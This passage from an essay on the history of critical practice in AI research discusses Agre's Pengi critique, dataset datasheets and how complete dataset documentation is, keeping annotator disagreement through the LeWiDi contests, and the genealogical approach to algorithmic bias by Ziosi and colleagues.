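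He lists four obstacles to any alternative. It is hard to notice all of one's assumptions, and hard to turn a new intuition into a working method. Colleagues will then describe the method as nothing new. Any real system also needs several methods, and combining the new one with borrowed ones makes it more like the old ways of working. Colleagues kept telling him that if his ideas were any good, he should write a program that outperformed theirs. He thought this unfair because it made him state his disagreement in the terms he disagreed with.

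I would not dismiss the colleagues so quickly.

Without some test of that kind, nobody can tell a deep objection from a change of vocabulary. Agre comes close to granting this in his later advice. He suggests that a critic who thinks a project rests on a mistake should first work out what practical problems the mistake ought to cause, then look for them in the results.

Pengi had successors. Agre reports that other researchers, including Rodney Brooks, were working along similar lines, and that by 1997 this approach was accepted within AI. But he doubts that his criticism was the reason. He thinks researchers cited the Pengi paper widely partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. He could not tell whether that interest had influenced his work.

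Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, praises Agre for showing that technical work contains unexamined philosophy, but argues that the attempt to program Martin Heidegger's account of everyday life was bound to fail. Heidegger held that human existence is open, meaning that people partly make themselves what they are, and Masís concludes that no program could capture this. He also reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, called Pengi "a dead end" because a rule dictated each response and the program learned nothing.

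Dreyfus's point about learning is fair, and Chapman had conceded it in 1989. Masís's argument is weaker. He says that if this side of existence could be programmed, it would not be what Heidegger meant, which settles the matter by definition. His argument also doesn't address the claim about planning, since a program can work without plans and still be nothing like a person.

Agre's term "critical technical practice" has lasted better than the program it described. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) lists projects that have used critical technical practice, including an audit of emotion classifiers and an attempt to recover lost ideas from the history of machine learning. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) applies Agre's warnings to software libraries for building agents out of language models, whose code contains assumptions about how minds work. But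 *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes AI research as having long lacked any deliberate habit of self-examination, as Agre complained in 1997.

### Datasheets

More recent reformers have asked engineers for documentation, which is easier to provide than a new way of thinking. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and others proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document answering standard questions about why and how the dataset was made and what it is suitable for. A completed datasheet would give a historian much of the information that Ding and colleagues had to reconstruct for the Adult dataset.

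Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked how much of this information people supply. They drew up a list of items based largely on the datasheet proposal and looked for each one on the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. Very few pages had more than half of the items that applied to them.

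| Information | Pages that gave it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tasks people had used the dataset for | 95 |
| Why its makers created it | 57 |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39 |
| When they collected the data | 19 |
| Other ways they could have sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 2 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |

The pages cover how to use a dataset in much more detail than how it came to be. The second-to-last row matters most to a genealogist, who needs a record of rejected options.

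These figures don't measure how many people adopted datasheets. The most popular datasets are often old, and none of the 50 from OpenML and UCI had been updated since the start of 2021. Rondina and colleagues also left out academic papers, where dataset makers may have explained more. The fairest test is the repository Hugging Face, because it supplies a documentation template and all 25 pages studied there were recent. Those pages were the most complete on average, but none described an alternative procedure.

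Documenting a choice also doesn't undo it. Högberg and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shrank its digits from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s were so limited. That reason is publicly known and no longer applies, but people who use classifiers trained on MNIST still have to shrink new images to fit.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers have changed the ground truth. The crockery team recorded one label for each photograph and threw away the votes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that teams should keep and publish every annotator's answer. She writes that a single label is reasonable for whether a picture contains a bird, but makes less sense for whether a comment is toxic, because careful people may differ without any of them being wrong. She cites a study of judgements about whether one sentence follows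 from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data.

Plank reported that interest was growing but that most teams still merged the votes. Even researchers who trained models on the full set of answers usually scored those models against a single correct label.

A series of contests called Learning With Disagreements has tried to change the scoring. Suppose six annotators out of ten call a vessel a cup and four call it a bowl. Model A is certain that it is a cup. Model B gives "cup" 45 per cent and "bowl" 55. By majority vote, A is right and B is wrong. But one of the contest's measures adds up the differences between the model's percentages and the annotators':

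A: |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8

B: |0.45 − 0.6| + |0.55 − 0.4| = 0.3

Lower is better, so B wins. The measure rewards a model for knowing that people disagree.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third contest. One task used 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, and annotators had judged whether the reply in each was ironic. Lower scores were better. Random guessing scored 0.687, and giving every exchange the most common split of votes scored 0.518. The best system scored 0.422, a clear but modest improvement.

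Predicting what each individual would say was harder. The best system got 28.9 per cent of these judgements wrong, against 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that simple rule. Results were much stronger on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the best system cut the error rate from 34.5 to 12.4 per cent. But the same four people had labelled that whole dataset, and the leading systems used their written explanations, which can easily reveal the label.

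The winning team found that an annotator's earlier answers helped prediction a lot, while age, gender and other background information hardly helped. Another team did benefit from knowing nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't show whether a system could predict the answers of someone new.

This is a real change in technical work, but the community making it is small. More than 130 groups registered for the 2023 contest, and 30 submitted predictions. In 2025, 53 individuals registered and 15 teams took part. The contests also keep the existing label scheme, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that "ironic or not" was a useful question. The reform has also taken the form of a benchmark, with baselines and a leaderboard, which is consistent with Agre's account of the field.

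### Genealogy as advice

In *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias*, Ziosi, Watson and Floridi (2024) use "genealogy" for something engineers could do with existing tools. They criticize researchers for usually treating a biased result as a fault to correct afterwards, and would rather treat it as evidence of the social and technical conditions that produced it.

One of their tools is the Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model puts an average applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent. For one applicant, income alone would raise this to 14 per cent, postcode alone to 18, and both together to 30. Income adds 4 points if we consider it first and 12 if we consider it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. Postcode adds 8 or 16 points, so its Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to the full 20-point increase.

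Ziosi and colleagues sort such tools into those that show whether race or gender is associated with an outcome, those that show what would follow from changing an input, and those that show whether a particular person would have been treated differently. They question all three because race and gender cannot be separated from a person's other characteristics. A woman's income and work history, for example, may depend on how employers treat women, so a man who matches her in everything else is not the same applicant with only gender changed.

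Ziosi and colleagues end with three recommendations. Developers and regulators should state which questions about fairness a tool can answer. The people a system discriminates against should not be solely responsible for correcting the discrimination. Explanations should name the conditions behind a discriminatory outcome instead of a single main cause. For the bank, this would mean asking why postcode predicts default. They answer that segregation in American cities restricted residents' access to credit, insurance and education, which left many of them poor and with a record of missed payments.

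The advice is sensible, but it isn't genealogy in the usual sense. Ziosi and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the word in a "philological sense", distinct from the tradition of Nietzsche and Foucault, to mean a constructive study of what makes a problem possible. They don't trace the history of any category, including "default" and "creditworthy". The bank can learn from the Shapley value of 12 that postcode matters, but it needs a historian to learn about segregation. They accept much of this when they suggest combining the tools with research into how the disparities arose. Their article is a proposal, and they don't report that anyone has followed it.

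### Did the histories cause the changes?

The dates suggest that genealogical criticism was not the original cause of these changes in technical work. Gebru and others proposed datasheets two years before Denton, Hanna and colleagues published their plan for a genealogy of datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues trace the case for keeping annotators' disagreements to work in computational linguistics from 2005, by researchers who had found that people reasonably interpret the same sentence in different ways. Plank mentions that Denton and others called in 2021 for the release of individual labels, but describes them as having reached the idea independently. ImageNet's makers had begun to revise its person categories before Crawford and Paglen published their criticism.

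The obvious rival explanation is that audits, scandals and laws prompted the changes, and there is some evidence for it. Plank cites audits that found programs performing very badly in practice as a reason to change how researchers score them. The *ImageNet Roulette* scandal may have hurried an announcement. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 2020 California law that lets defendants use statistics to argue that racial bias affected their case. Such laws give companies a motive to explain their systems' results, but that doesn't show that anyone changed a label scheme because of them. Audits and scandals also don't explain why linguists were worrying about annotators in 2005.

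The histories have had a clearer effect on how researchers argue. Högberg and colleagues draw on Woodhouse, Jaton and Kang, and they published their case at a leading machine learning conference. Agre would have struggled to get attention there for any work that lacked a working program. Högberg and colleagues say the field still has no standard way to record the choices behind a ground truth.

The best evidence of what changes engineers' habits comes from the forms that dataset repositories provide. Rondina and colleagues looked for links to papers or systems that had used each dataset, and found them on 23 of the 25 pages from Hugging Face and all 25 from UCI, but on none of the 50 from Kaggle and OpenML. They attribute such contrasts to the forms, since people supply the information that a repository has a place for. Differences between the datasets could hardly explain so sharp a split.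 If a repository added a field for the label schemes that a team had considered and rejected, more than two teams in a hundred would probably fill it in.
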